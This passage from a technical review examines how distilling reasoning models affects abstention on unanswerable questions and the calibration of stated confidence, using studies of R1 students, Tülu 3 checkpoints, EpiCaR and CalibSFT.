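If the judge made errors at the same rate on all models, they would hide part of the drop rather than create it. Its reported recall was 0.83 and its precision 0.86, which together with 88% accuracy imply that it also mistook about 9% of definite answers for abstentions. For a model that truly abstains on a share t of the questions, the judge would on average report

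measured recall = 0.83 t + 0.09 (1 − t) = 0.09 + 0.74 t

The measured difference between two models would thus be about three-quarters of the true difference, so the measured drop of 0.24 would correspond to a true drop of about 0.32.

The judge's errors could explain the drop only if it missed many more of the students' abstentions. For s1.1 to be as good at abstaining as its starting model, the judge would have to recognize only about half of s1.1's abstentions instead of 83%. Larger judges would not obviously have done better, since Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct agreed with the annotators 88% of the time and GPT-4o 89%.

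#### The token limit and the forced answer

The reasoning models had 4,000 tokens for reasoning and another 4,000 for the answer. If a trace reached its limit, the test cut it off and made the model answer. At least two of the three s1.1 traces that Kirichenko and colleagues print break off mid-sentence, including the one about the bolts. The test also inserted "Final Answer:" after s1.1's reasoning, which encourages a definite answer, but gave the instruct models no such prompt.

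The token limit probably changed some responses, but it is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If s1.1 had mainly needed more tokens to abstain, its recall should have risen with the limit, but it did not. R1-Distill-Llama-70B often finished its reasoning in fewer than 512 tokens on GSM8K and UMWP, far below the limit, and still abstained much less than its starting model. The effect of the inserted words is harder to rule out for s1.1.

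#### A replication with newer models

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) report a replication that avoids several of these problems. They compared instruct and reasoning versions of six model families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. They let the models write up to 10,000 tokens without forcing an answer, and used a different judge, from the Qwen3 family. They also warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was. Besides a sample from AbstentionBench, they used grade-school problems from which other researchers had removed a single number, a subtler omission than leaving out all the context.

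Every reasoning model did worse at abstaining than at answering. Overall, the instruct models did better at abstaining than at answering, a result that came from four of the six families. In a logistic regression, the gap between answering and abstaining was 1.67 larger on the log-odds scale for the reasoning models (95% credible interval 1.54 to 1.80).

This gap would also widen if a reasoning model became better at answering and abstained as often as before, so it overstates how much abstention declined. Only one of the six reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is identified as a distilled student. It was trained from a base model but is compared with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The replication supports the finding that reasoning models abstain poorly, but it is weaker evidence that learning from traces is the cause.

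Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that on unanswerable questions, the traces first mentioned that information was missing within about their first quarter. The models then kept going, typically estimating the missing number and calculating with it. By comparison, people who took a similar test spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

### Abstention at each stage of training

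Developers usually release only finished models, so it is hard to tell which stage of training reduced abstention. But the Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints of its Tülu 3 models after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested each checkpoint and the pretrained Llama 3.1 models from which Tülu 3 started. Each cell gives accuracy and then abstention recall.

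| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.50, 0.49 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.65, 0.43 | 0.70, 0.57 |
| After preference training | 0.74, 0.53 | 0.79, 0.67 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.75, 0.51 | 0.79, 0.66 |

Preference training raised recall by 0.10 at both sizes, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 0.01 or 0.02. Kirichenko and colleagues emphasize this loss, although it is about a tenth of the loss they measured in the two students trained on traces.

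Supervised fine-tuning had little effect on the smaller model's average recall and raised the larger model's. But recall dropped sharply on questions whose context lacks a key detail, such as the shortened mathematics problems. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data had too few examples of this kind. The data included part of CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with. AbstentionBench contains other questions from CoCoNot, so some of the gains may come from practice on similar questions.

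Tülu's supervised data are a broad mix of instructions, not mainly long reasoning traces. The results show that supervised fine-tuning can make a model abstain less on one kind of question and more on others, depending on the training data.

R1-Distill-Llama-70B has a recall of 0.46, close to the 0.49 of the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B. Fine-tuning on traces may have erased most of what the model had learned about abstaining during instruct training, which would also fit the sharp fall in declined questions that Zeng and colleagues found.

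### Missing unanswerable questions as a rival cause

The students might have lost the ability to abstain because a filter removed wrong answers, or because their training sets had few or no unanswerable questions. These causes are easy to confuse, since training sets built from questions with checkable answers normally have both features.

The s1.1 result favors the second explanation. Its training set included many traces with wrong answers, yet the model lost more recall than R1-Distill-Llama-70B, whose reasoning data had been filtered for correctness. A large loss can therefore occur without a correctness filter. The two models differ in many other ways, including the size of their training sets, so the comparison cannot show whether filtering makes the loss larger.

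In a more controlled test, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*) used reinforcement learning to train four models on competition mathematics problems that all had answers. (They use RFT for reinforcement fine-tuning; in this report it means rejection-sampling fine-tuning.) A correct answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right had a higher expected reward than abstaining. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 8% of UMWP questions, down from 30%.

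They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by deleting key information or making it vague, and a manual check of a sample found that 87% were unanswerable. The table shows the results after training with and without these problems.

| Model | Refusals on UMWP | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
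| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.43 → 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.70 → 0.70 |

Changing the questions while keeping the reward for answerable problems the same was enough to restore most refusals in three models. The smallest model learned to refuse only once 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Accuracy fell on some other problem sets, by up to 0.10 on a small set of competition problems.

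Shi and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions rose from 0.09 to 0.99, and conclude that the model learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But all the answerable questions they tested were mathematical. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would score just as well, so the result does not show that Qwen could tell known facts from unknown ones.

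Tsvilodub and colleagues found the same remedy effective on reasoning models, one of which was R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used reinforcement learning with about 60% unanswerable questions. All three of their reward rules raised abstention, including one that rewarded only correct responses. The rule they recommend also penalizes text after the point where the model notices the gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

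Here n is the number of sentences in the trace, k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information, and "correct" is 1 or 0. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and abstains at once, the score is 1. If it writes 30 more sentences and then gives a number, the score is 0.125. This rule raised recall by 15 to 18 percentage points on average across four models and made traces 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

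#### Filters that keep refusals

A correctness filter can keep unanswerable questions in the training data. *OCC-RAG* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from supplied documents and learns from traces written by a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. Each trace must include a judgment of whether the question is answerable, followed by the answer. The filter drops a trace if its answer to an answerable question does not match the reference, or if it contains a definite answer to an unanswerable one.

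*Abstain-R1* (2026) takes a similar approach, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on DeepSeek-V3 traces for about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. On the unanswerable ones, the response must decline, then name the missing information or ask for it.

*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) measures how often distilled models abstain on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages that do not always contain the answer. The researchers kept only the questions that a strong teacher answered correctly at least once in eight attempts and a weak teacher never did. About 27% of the remaining questions were unanswerable for one pair of models and 50% for the other. The best students abstained correctly on 72% and 73% of the unanswerable test questions, more often than the strong teacher. Students trained with other distillation methods reached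 about 70%. The students learned to abstain even though the filter selected questions by whether the teachers answered correctly, but they were trained by on-policy distillation, not on a fixed set of traces.

Adding unanswerable questions may not help with the other two kinds of difficult question. The OCC-RAG filter drops any trace that declines an answerable question, because it doesn't match the reference, even if the model can't answer the question and declining is sensible. The student learns to abstain when the question lacks necessary information, but not when the student itself lacks the knowledge or skill to answer. SimpleQA questions always have an answer, so this training doesn't teach the student to lower its confidence on them.

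## Whether students inherit their teachers' calibration

The distilled model that answered 7% of the SimpleQA questions correctly learned from DeepSeek-R1, which answers about 30% correctly. Some of the student's unjustified confidence may come from this teacher, perhaps because the student learned to write the teacher's assured sentences without learning the facts behind them.

Suppose a teacher can date most historical treaties and states each year confidently, which is appropriate because it is nearly always right. A smaller student trains on hundreds of these confident answers but cannot store all the years. When a user asks about a treaty whose year it has not stored, it may state a wrong year just as confidently. A correctness filter makes this more likely, because every confidently stated year in the training data then leads to a right answer. Zeng and colleagues similarly suggest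 that small distilled models are worse at recognizing the limits of their knowledge.

The opposite expectation is that the student also learns the teacher's habit of checking its work. Yoon and colleagues show a trace in which R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answers a history question with "Cleisthenes", the correct name, at every point where they stopped it. Its confidence rose when it recalled another of Cleisthenes' reforms, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. But the student had not learned to rate its own confidence. Although the prompt asked for a step-by-step assessment, the model rarely wrote one until the researchers forced that step into its reasoning.

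Each expectation could be right for a different kind of question. Checking a sum takes another calculation, which students can do, but checking a date takes a second fact, which they may not have. If students learn to check, they should come closest to their teachers' calibration in mathematics and fall furthest short on facts.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student

Zeng and colleagues gave the teacher the same tests as its students. Each cell shows the result for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and then for DeepSeek-R1.

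| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 65.7%, 68.0% | 0.240, 0.136 | 0.813, 0.942 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 62.6%, 68.7% | 0.217, 0.082 | 0.798, 0.793 |
| SuperGPQA | 48.1%, 60.3% | 0.352, 0.160 | 0.659, 0.657 |
| LiveBench | 73.3%, 89.3% | 0.152, 0.081 | 0.777, 0.908 |
| SimpleQA | 7.3%, 29.7% | 0.702, 0.324 | 0.611, 0.705 |
| FreshQA | 36.3%, 53.5% | 0.483, 0.299 | 0.769, 0.767 |

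The teacher had lower ECE than the student on all six benchmarks with all three prompts. The gap was smaller on AIME (0.10) than on SimpleQA (0.38), as the checking explanation predicts. However, the student was also nearly as accurate as the teacher on AIME and only a quarter as accurate on SimpleQA, which would produce the same pattern if both models were equally confident.

The two effects can be separated roughly by assuming that both models were overconfident in every bin. ECE is then average confidence minus accuracy, so

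ECE gap = (teacher's accuracy − student's accuracy) + (student's confidence − teacher's confidence)

If the student had copied the teacher's confidence, the second term would be zero. It is close to zero on FreshQA, where the ECE gap is 0.184 and the accuracy gap is 0.172. But the student comes out more confident than its teacher by about 0.07 on GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA, 0.08 on AIME and 0.15 on SimpleQA. On LiveBench's logic puzzles, it comes out 0.09 less confident. The assumption is least safe on these puzzles, because a teacher that is right 89% of the time may well be underconfident in some bins.

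A likely explanation for why a student is more confident than its teacher is that the teacher lowers its confidence on questions it will probably get wrong, and the student does so much less. Copying the teacher's general level of confidence would not produce this difference. On Zeng and colleagues' factual questions, R1's average confidence was at most 0.66 on those that its instruct counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, also attempted, and at most 0.49 on those that V3 declined. The student's limits, based on what its own counterpart attempted and declined, were 0.82 and 0.75. V3 declined far fewer questions than the student's counterpart did, so the declined sets may differ in difficulty. R1's confidence also dropped markedly on science questions that it needed a long trace to answer, more than the smaller models' confidence did.

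The student did decline questions about as rarely as its teacher. R1 declined 81 of the roughly 4,900 factual questions and the student declined 76, whereas V3 declined 480. Answering nearly every question is less harmful in the teacher than in the student, because the teacher gets more of them right and gives its weak guesses lower confidence.

On GPQA-Diamond, SuperGPQA and FreshQA, the AUROCs of student and teacher differed by 0.005 or less. The student ranked its answers about as well as the teacher did. Its main fault was overconfidence, which a fitted correction could reduce. On the other three benchmarks, the teacher's AUROC was higher by 0.09 to 0.13, and a correction that keeps the order of the scores cannot close that gap.

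The teacher's good calibration is fragile. When Zeng and colleagues asked R1 to review its answer in a second round, R1's ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551, while the student's rose only from 0.702 to 0.725. On AIME, the two models had nearly equal ECEs after the same prompt, at 0.167 and 0.193.

### Separating size from training method

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as this student, and its developers trained it with reinforcement learning. Its advantage could come from its size or from that training. The traces also came from an intermediate version of R1, while Zeng and colleagues tested the released version, which had more training, so the student may have learned from a teacher with somewhat different calibration.

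Two other comparisons in the same data suggest how much size and reinforcement learning each matter. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter students learned from the same traces, and the larger one had the lower ECE on all six benchmarks, so size (or the accuracy that comes with it) appears to improve calibration. Skywork-OR1-32B is the 32-billion-parameter student after further training on mathematics with reinforcement learning, so comparing the two shows the effect of reinforcement learning at a fixed size.

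| Benchmark | Student's ECE | After reinforcement learning | Teacher's ECE | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.240 | 0.183 | 0.136 | 55% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.217 | 0.174 | 0.082 | 32% |
| SuperGPQA | 0.352 | 0.298 | 0.160 | 28% |
| LiveBench | 0.152 | 0.074 | 0.081 | all |
| SimpleQA | 0.702 | 0.624 | 0.324 | 21% |
| FreshQA | 0.483 | 0.442 | 0.299 | 22% |

Reinforcement learning closed half or more of the gap on AIME and the logic puzzles, but only about a fifth on factual questions. Mathematical training cannot supply missing facts, and Skywork still answered only 6.8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so much of the factual gap probably exists because the smaller model knows less. Skywork was trained differently from R1, so these fractions only roughly indicate how much of the teacher's calibration came from reinforcement learning.

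In an earlier experiment, Xi and colleagues trained a student on unfiltered traces from Qwen3-14B, a teacher of the same size and with the same pretraining. The student ended up with nearly the same poor calibration as its teacher, so a student can apparently copy its teacher's confidence when the two models are this similar.

### An 8-billion-parameter student that sounds surer than its teacher

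Gani and colleagues compared the wording and token-level confidence of R1-0528, a later release of R1, with those of an 8-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek trained on its traces. They tested both models on Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA and scored confidence with DeepConf, which uses the five most likely tokens at each position.

On both benchmarks, the student used more decisive wording than the teacher and had higher token-level confidence, but it was less accurate, which fits the imitation argument. The student's DeepConf score was 0.726 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it answered 6.3% of the questions correctly, and 0.843 on SuperGPQA, where it answered 40.4% correctly.

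Their summary score hides this difference. On SuperGPQA it is 0.769 for the teacher and 0.766 for the student, and on Humanity's Last Exam it is higher for the student (0.785 against 0.736). The score measures how closely a model's wording matches its token-level confidence. Gani and colleagues sort the traces by confidence, divide them into bins of equal size, average the faithfulness in each bin, and weight each bin by the width of the confidence range it covers:

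score = Σⱼ wⱼ fⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here fⱼ is the average faithfulness in bin j and wⱼ is the bin's width. If half the traces have confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 and an average faithfulness of 0.9, and the other half have confidence between 0.7 and 1.0 and an average faithfulness of 0.7, the score is (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.4 = 0.75. Weighting by width prevents a model from scoring high just because most of its traces fall in one narrow range where its wording happens to fit.

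The faithfulness score depends only on the distance between wording and confidence, so two models can have the same score with very different levels of confidence. Suppose a teacher's wording is rated 0.50 and its confidence is 0.65, while a student's wording is rated 0.75 and its confidence is 0.90. Both have a faithfulness of 0.85. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student 40%, the teacher's confidence is 0.05 too high and the student's is 0.50 too high.

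The student scored well above Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model built on the same base without R1's traces, because the student's wording and confidence are closer together. Its wording is more confident than Qwen3-8B's, but its token probabilities are less confident. Gani and colleagues conclude that how a distilled model expresses confidence is not a reliable guide to how its teacher does.

Some features of the test could exaggerate the difference between student and teacher. Gani and colleagues ran a lower-precision version of R1, which may have shifted its token probabilities. Many of the student's traces on these two benchmarks also ran close to the limit of about 20,000 tokens, whereas those of QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, varied more in length. The student may have learned to keep checking without learning when to stop. If some of its longest traces were repetitive, their tokens would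 be easy to predict, which alone would raise its DeepConf score.

### Sampled text and full probabilities

A student that trains on traces sees only the tokens the teacher wrote, and not how likely the teacher thought each one was. The other option is to train on the teacher's full probabilities. At each position, the teacher gives every possible token a a probability p(a), the student gives it q(a), and training minimises

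−Σ p(a) log q(a)

summed over all tokens. The minimum is at q = p, where the student reproduces the teacher's uncertainty exactly. With sampled text, the loss at each position is −log q(x) for the one token x that the teacher wrote. If x is an exact sample from p, the expected loss is the same sum as above. Sampled text therefore teaches the same probabilities on average, though with more noise, because the student usually sees only one token for each context.

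This equality fails when the developer changes how the text is sampled or selected. For the question about numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 5, suppose each answer is a single token and the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.6 to 301, 0.3 to the correct 400 and 0.1 to 500.

| What the student trains on | Target for 301 | Target for 400 | Target for 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
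| Samples at a temperature of 1 (average) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Samples at a temperature of 0.6 (average) | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| The teacher's most likely token only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Samples filtered for correct answers | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The filter gives the student the best answer to this question, but it also removes the evidence that the teacher was right only three times in ten. Even a student that copied the filtered traces perfectly would not inherit the teacher's calibration, because the traces no longer contain the teacher's error rate. They retain only the uncertainty in the wording, such as a "wait" before a corrected step. The choice of teachers also matters. Karouzos and colleagues blamed the Olmo 3 models' loss of variety partly on having only two teachers.

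Developers have practical reasons to use text anyway. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that storing one full distribution over their vocabulary of 32,168 tokens takes about 129 kilobytes. At that rate, the distributions for a 10,000-token trace would take about 1.3 gigabytes.

### Pretraining on a teacher's probabilities

Busbridge and colleagues compared training students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities with training them on only its most likely (top-1) token. The students were pretrained on ordinary web text, not on reasoning traces. They measured next-token calibration, meaning whether the probability of a model's most likely next token matches how often that token actually comes next. This does not show whether a model's answers to questions are right.

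The teachers were very well calibrated on this measure, with an ECE between 0.004 and 0.006 at all seven sizes tested. Each student had 198 million parameters. The table shows how the two kinds of student performed when measured against the real text and against the teacher's own top choices.

| Student trained on | Judged against the real text | Judged against the teacher's top choice | Calibration on real text after more training |
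|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | Well calibrated | Underconfident | Better |
| Top-1 tokens | Overconfident | Well calibrated | Worse |

A student trained on its teacher's top-1 tokens learns to predict the teacher's most likely choice, so its confidence is accurate for that choice but too high for the real text. More training made its confidence more accurate for the teacher's choices but less accurate for the real text, so the overconfidence did not come from too little data. Larger teachers reduced the error, presumably because their top choices were more often right.

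The same distinction may apply to a student trained on reasoning traces. Its probabilities could estimate fairly well what the teacher would write next while overstating the chance that the final answer is right. The parallel is loose because traces are normally samples rather than top-1 tokens, and where they fall between the two rows of the table depends on the temperature and the filter.

The students trained on full probabilities are evidence against the simplest form of the imitation argument. They were far smaller than most of their teachers and could not have learned everything those teachers had, yet they did not become overconfident. The treaty example suggests why. If the teacher gives a different year a high probability for each of a hundred treaties, and the student cannot tell the treaties apart, the student minimizes its loss by spreading its probability over many years, so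 its confidence in any one year is low, as it should be. But the firm phrasing around the year is the same for every treaty, so the student can learn it with near certainty. On this reasoning, imitation would distort a student's wording more than its probabilities.

Busbridge and colleagues also measured the disagreement between student and teacher directly. They grouped predictions by one model's confidence and compared the two models' averages:

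distributional ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |teacher's average confidence in bin m − student's average confidence in bin m|

Busbridge and colleagues found that students trained on full probabilities matched the teacher least well where it was most confident. The top-1 students were overconfident at every level of teacher confidence, except that those with the largest teachers were underconfident where the teacher was most confident. The mismatch between student and teacher grew with the teacher's size, and beyond a certain point a better teacher produced a worse student. The researchers call this the capacity gap. It is one reason to expect trouble when a 671-billion-parameter model teaches one with 8 billion, though they observed it on much smaller models.

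Gani and colleagues' student did not inherit its teacher's token-level confidence; its own was higher. It trained on a limited set of sampled traces rather than on billions of tokens with full probabilities, and any of the departures from exact sampling could have made it more confident. Their comparison does not show which one did.

Training on only part of the teacher's distribution also raises the student's loss. When Busbridge and colleagues stored only the 128 most likely tokens at each position, the loss on held-out text rose by 0.11. When they stored the smallest set of tokens that covered 90% of the probability, it rose by 0.13. Giving the real next token, which doesn't come from the teacher, 30% of the weight in training brought the loss with 128 tokens back to within 0.01 of the original. They didn't measure calibration in this test.

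### When the teacher's probabilities are wrong

A student trained on a teacher's full probabilities can inherit a good teacher's uncertainty or a bad teacher's overconfidence. Brown and Russell (2026) tested this with small classifiers in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*. The student was DeBERTa-v3-base, an 86-million-parameter model that picks one of the listed options without writing any reasoning. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the questions were five-option algebra word problems from the AQuA-RAT dataset.

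One student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the five options. Another learned from a probe, a small two-layer network that Brown and Russell had trained to predict the correct option from the teacher's hidden states. In both cases, the correct answers also had 30% of the weight in the student's training:

loss = 0.7 × (distance from the teacher's or probe's probabilities) + 0.3 × (loss on the correct answer)

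They measured calibration by comparing average confidence with accuracy.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Excess confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 |
| Student of the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Probe on the teacher's hidden states | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 |

The first student inherited most of its teacher's excess confidence, even though its confidence was lower. The second student had less than a third as much excess confidence. Its accuracy was only 2.8 points higher, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. The teacher's hidden states evidently contained better information about the answers than its output probabilities did, much as Xi and colleagues found for stated confidence in a reasoning model.

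These differences give only a lower limit on ECE. Brown and Russell do not report the confidence of a student trained on the correct answers alone. Such a student might also have been overconfident, in which case only part of the 21.4 points would come from the teacher. Both students were also barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time.

For reasoning models, the closest test of learning from a teacher's probabilities is the on-policy distillation in Li and colleagues' study. The on-policy student's confidence was more informative before reasoning than that of the student fine-tuned on filtered traces, but it was misleading late in its own traces. The students differed both in whose text they trained on and in the signal they received from the teacher, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

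## Whether training on the discarded wrong answers restores calibration

Filtering reasoning traces for correctness removes information about how often a model fails. If this makes models overconfident, training on the discarded wrong answers should reduce their overconfidence. To avoid teaching a model to imitate wrong solutions, developers use them as confidence examples, which train the model to assign low confidence to a wrong answer it reads.

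A short calculation explains why confidence examples need failures. Suppose a model is right a share p of the time on some group of questions and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It trains on the label "yes" for right answers and "no" for wrong ones, and puts probability c on "yes". Its average loss is

−p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c)

which is lowest at c = p. For the count of integers divisible by neither 2 nor 5, where three samples in ten reached 400, the best c is 0.3. If a filter drops the wrong answers first, the loss becomes −log c and the best c is 1.

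Ordinary filtered traces have no confidence labels, however, so this calculation does not apply directly to STaR, RFT or trace distillation. Labels might also improve a model that filtering never harmed, so finding that they help would not show that filtering had harmed calibration.

### A yes-or-no self-check added to STaR

Yeom and colleagues built EpiCaR on the STaR loop. In each of three rounds, the model generates several traces for every MATH training problem. EpiCaR uses each trace with a right answer as a worked solution, as STaR does, and also as a self-check example, which trains the model to answer "yes" when given the problem and the trace. It uses a trace with a wrong answer only as a self-check example, with the answer "no". In the counting example, STaR would train on the three of the ten traces that reach 400, and EpiCaR would add ten self-checks, three with "yes" and seven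 with "no".

Formatting errors could corrupt these labels. If a sound solution never puts its answer in the required box, the grader marks it wrong, and the resulting "no" trains the model to assign low confidence to good reasoning. To prevent this, Yeom and colleagues insert the start of a boxed answer whenever a model would otherwise stop without one. They report that performance collapsed without this step.

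The table gives the self-check results after STaR and then after EpiCaR, for the same six pretrained models as before.

| Model | MATH ECE | MATH AUROC | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.838 → 0.871 | 0.491 → 0.573 | 0.840 → 0.922 | 0.478 → 0.645 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.382 → 0.108 | 0.562 → 0.568 | 0.284 → 0.020 | 0.497 → 0.606 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.494 → 0.415 | 0.570 → 0.595 | 0.338 → 0.223 | 0.561 → 0.565 |
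| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.124 → 0.297 | 0.430 → 0.637 | 0.541 → 0.671 | 0.493 → 0.660 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.273 → 0.137 | 0.765 → 0.835 | 0.099 → 0.132 | 0.693 → 0.756 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.179 → 0.131 | 0.710 → 0.797 | 0.215 → 0.364 | 0.678 → 0.722 |

AUROC rose in all twelve comparisons, and in both comparisons on the MBPP programming problems. Accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve. ECE fell in only six: four on MATH, the dataset the models were trained on, and two on GSM8K.

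The rises in ECE on GSM8K look like underconfidence in the Qwen models. After EpiCaR, Qwen-3-8B answered 89% of those problems correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.11 of its ECE of 0.364. It was trained on the self-check with MATH problems, about half of which it got wrong, and its confidence apparently stayed similarly low on GSM8K. STaR seemed to make Qwen-3-4B overconfident instead.

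A change in the general level of confidence also explains the largest gain. ECE on MATH fell by 0.274 for Llama-3-3B, but AUROC rose by only 0.006. Training brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy of 8.6%, but giving every answer a confidence of 0.086 would have produced a better Brier score (0.078) than the model's own confidence did (0.097).

Llama-3-1B is an exception. It solved about 3% of the test problems, so nearly all its self-check labels must have been "no", yet its average confidence stayed above 0.8. Yeom and colleagues suggest that a model this weak generates too few correct traces to learn how they differ from wrong ones. That could explain why its confidence ranks answers poorly, but not why it kept outputting "yes" after training mostly on "no".

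#### Repair or new skill

The gains in AUROC are the best evidence for EpiCaR, but they more than reverse the damage from filtering. On MATH, all six models ended with a higher AUROC than they had before any fine-tuning. Qwen-3-1.7B ranked its answers worse than chance even before fine-tuning, so filtering did not cause the poor ranking, and the model must have learned something new from the labels. STaR never gives a model practice at the self-check, and practice alone could account for much of the difference.

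The filter should affect sampling agreement more directly than any other signal. STaR had worsened agreement's calibration for the two largest Qwen models. EpiCaR lowered the ECE of agreement from STaR's 0.123 to 0.111 for Qwen-3-4B and from 0.101 to 0.096 for Qwen-3-8B, which undid about a fifth of the harm. This is a small change on 500 problems and might be chance. A small effect also makes sense, because a "no" label teaches the model to judge a wrong trace and does not directly make it less likely to write one.

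To show that the labels repair damage from the filter, Yeom and colleagues would have had to give the starting models the same self-check training. If those models improved as much as the STaR models did, the labels would be useful, but not because they repair damage from the filter.

### A target that blends difficulty and correctness

EpiCaR labels each trace only "yes" or "no", so a trace that reaches 400 gets "yes" whether the model solves the question three times in ten or every time. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed CalibSFT, which trains a model to state a numerical confidence that depends on both the question and the answer. A calibration reward in reinforcement learning can act only on confidence values that a model already writes, and the reasoning models the team had tested rarely stated one below 0.5.

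They sampled 50 responses to each mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, which its developers had already trained to reason, and replaced the confidence at the end of each response with

target = λ × (share of the 50 responses that were right) + (1 − λ) × (1 if this response is right, 0 if wrong)

They set λ to 0.5. If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the success rate is 0.6. Each right response then gets 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8, and each wrong one gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The average is (30 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.3) / 50 = 0.6, which equals the success rate. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by stating 0.6 every time, but one that can has a reason to state a higher number for the right ones.

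Right answers are sure to get higher targets than wrong ones only if λ, the weight on the success rate, is at most 0.5. With λ at 0.75, a wrong answer to a question that the model solves 90% of the time would get a target of 0.675, while a right answer to one it solves 10% of the time would get only 0.325. With λ at 0.5, the targets would be 0.45 and 0.55. In a smaller experiment, AUROC on mathematics was 0.797 with λ at 0.5, 0.759 at 0.75 and 0.681 at zero, where the targets are right-or-wrong labels like EpiCaR's.

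The training loss has two equally weighted parts. The part for the confidence tokens uses every response, but the part for the reasoning and the answer uses only correct ones. The model thus learns to assign low confidence to its wrong solutions without learning to write them.

Without balancing, most of the targets would have been exactly 0 or 1, so Wang and colleagues drew 349 responses for each of the 100 possible target values. This made half of the training responses wrong and the average target 0.5, regardless of the model's real accuracy.

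The table compares Qwen3-8B before and after this fine-tuning, without any later reinforcement learning.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight mathematics tests | 59.3% → 58.5% | 0.344 → 0.142 | 0.719 → 0.799 |
| AIME 2024 | 48.2% → 47.1% | 0.425 → 0.077 | 0.819 → 0.890 |
| MinervaMath | 47.5% → 44.9% | 0.477 → 0.174 | 0.608 → 0.663 |
| MATH-500 | 84.5% → 84.0% | 0.133 → 0.141 | 0.652 → 0.815 |
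| GSM8K | 94.4% → 94.6% | 0.034 → 0.306 | 0.679 → 0.665 |
| Average of eight general tests | 45.4% → 46.4% | 0.469 → 0.255 | 0.657 → 0.612 |

Accuracy barely changed on average, so the gains in ECE come from changes in confidence. The gains are largest where the model is right about half the time, and on GSM8K calibration became far worse. Accuracy there was 94.6% and ECE was 0.306, so the model's average confidence must have been between 0.64 and 0.75. An average target of 0.5 suits hard tests but pulls confidence too low on easy ones, as EpiCaR's "no" labels apparently did. The method also transferred poorly to the general tests, most of which ask factual questions. ECE fell on them, but the ranking of answers got worse.

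### Removing the wrong answers again

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of CalibSFT that leave out some of the wrong answers. Comparing these versions gives better evidence about the effect of the wrong answers, because they start from the same model and set the targets in the same way. The table gives averages over the eight mathematics tests.

| Responses that train the reasoning | Responses that train the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
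|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 |
| Correct only | Correct only | 59.9% | 0.170 | 0.776 |
| All | All | 58.5% | 0.169 | 0.767 |
| Correct only | All (CalibSFT) | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 |

The model trained without wrong responses still achieved 86% of the full reduction in ECE and about 70% of the gain in AUROC. However, its targets did reflect how often it failed. For example, a right answer to a question that the model solved 10 times in 50 had a target of 0.6, which took the 40 failures into account. Most of the benefit seems to come from information about how often the model fails on each kind of question, and a smaller part from training on the failed attempts.

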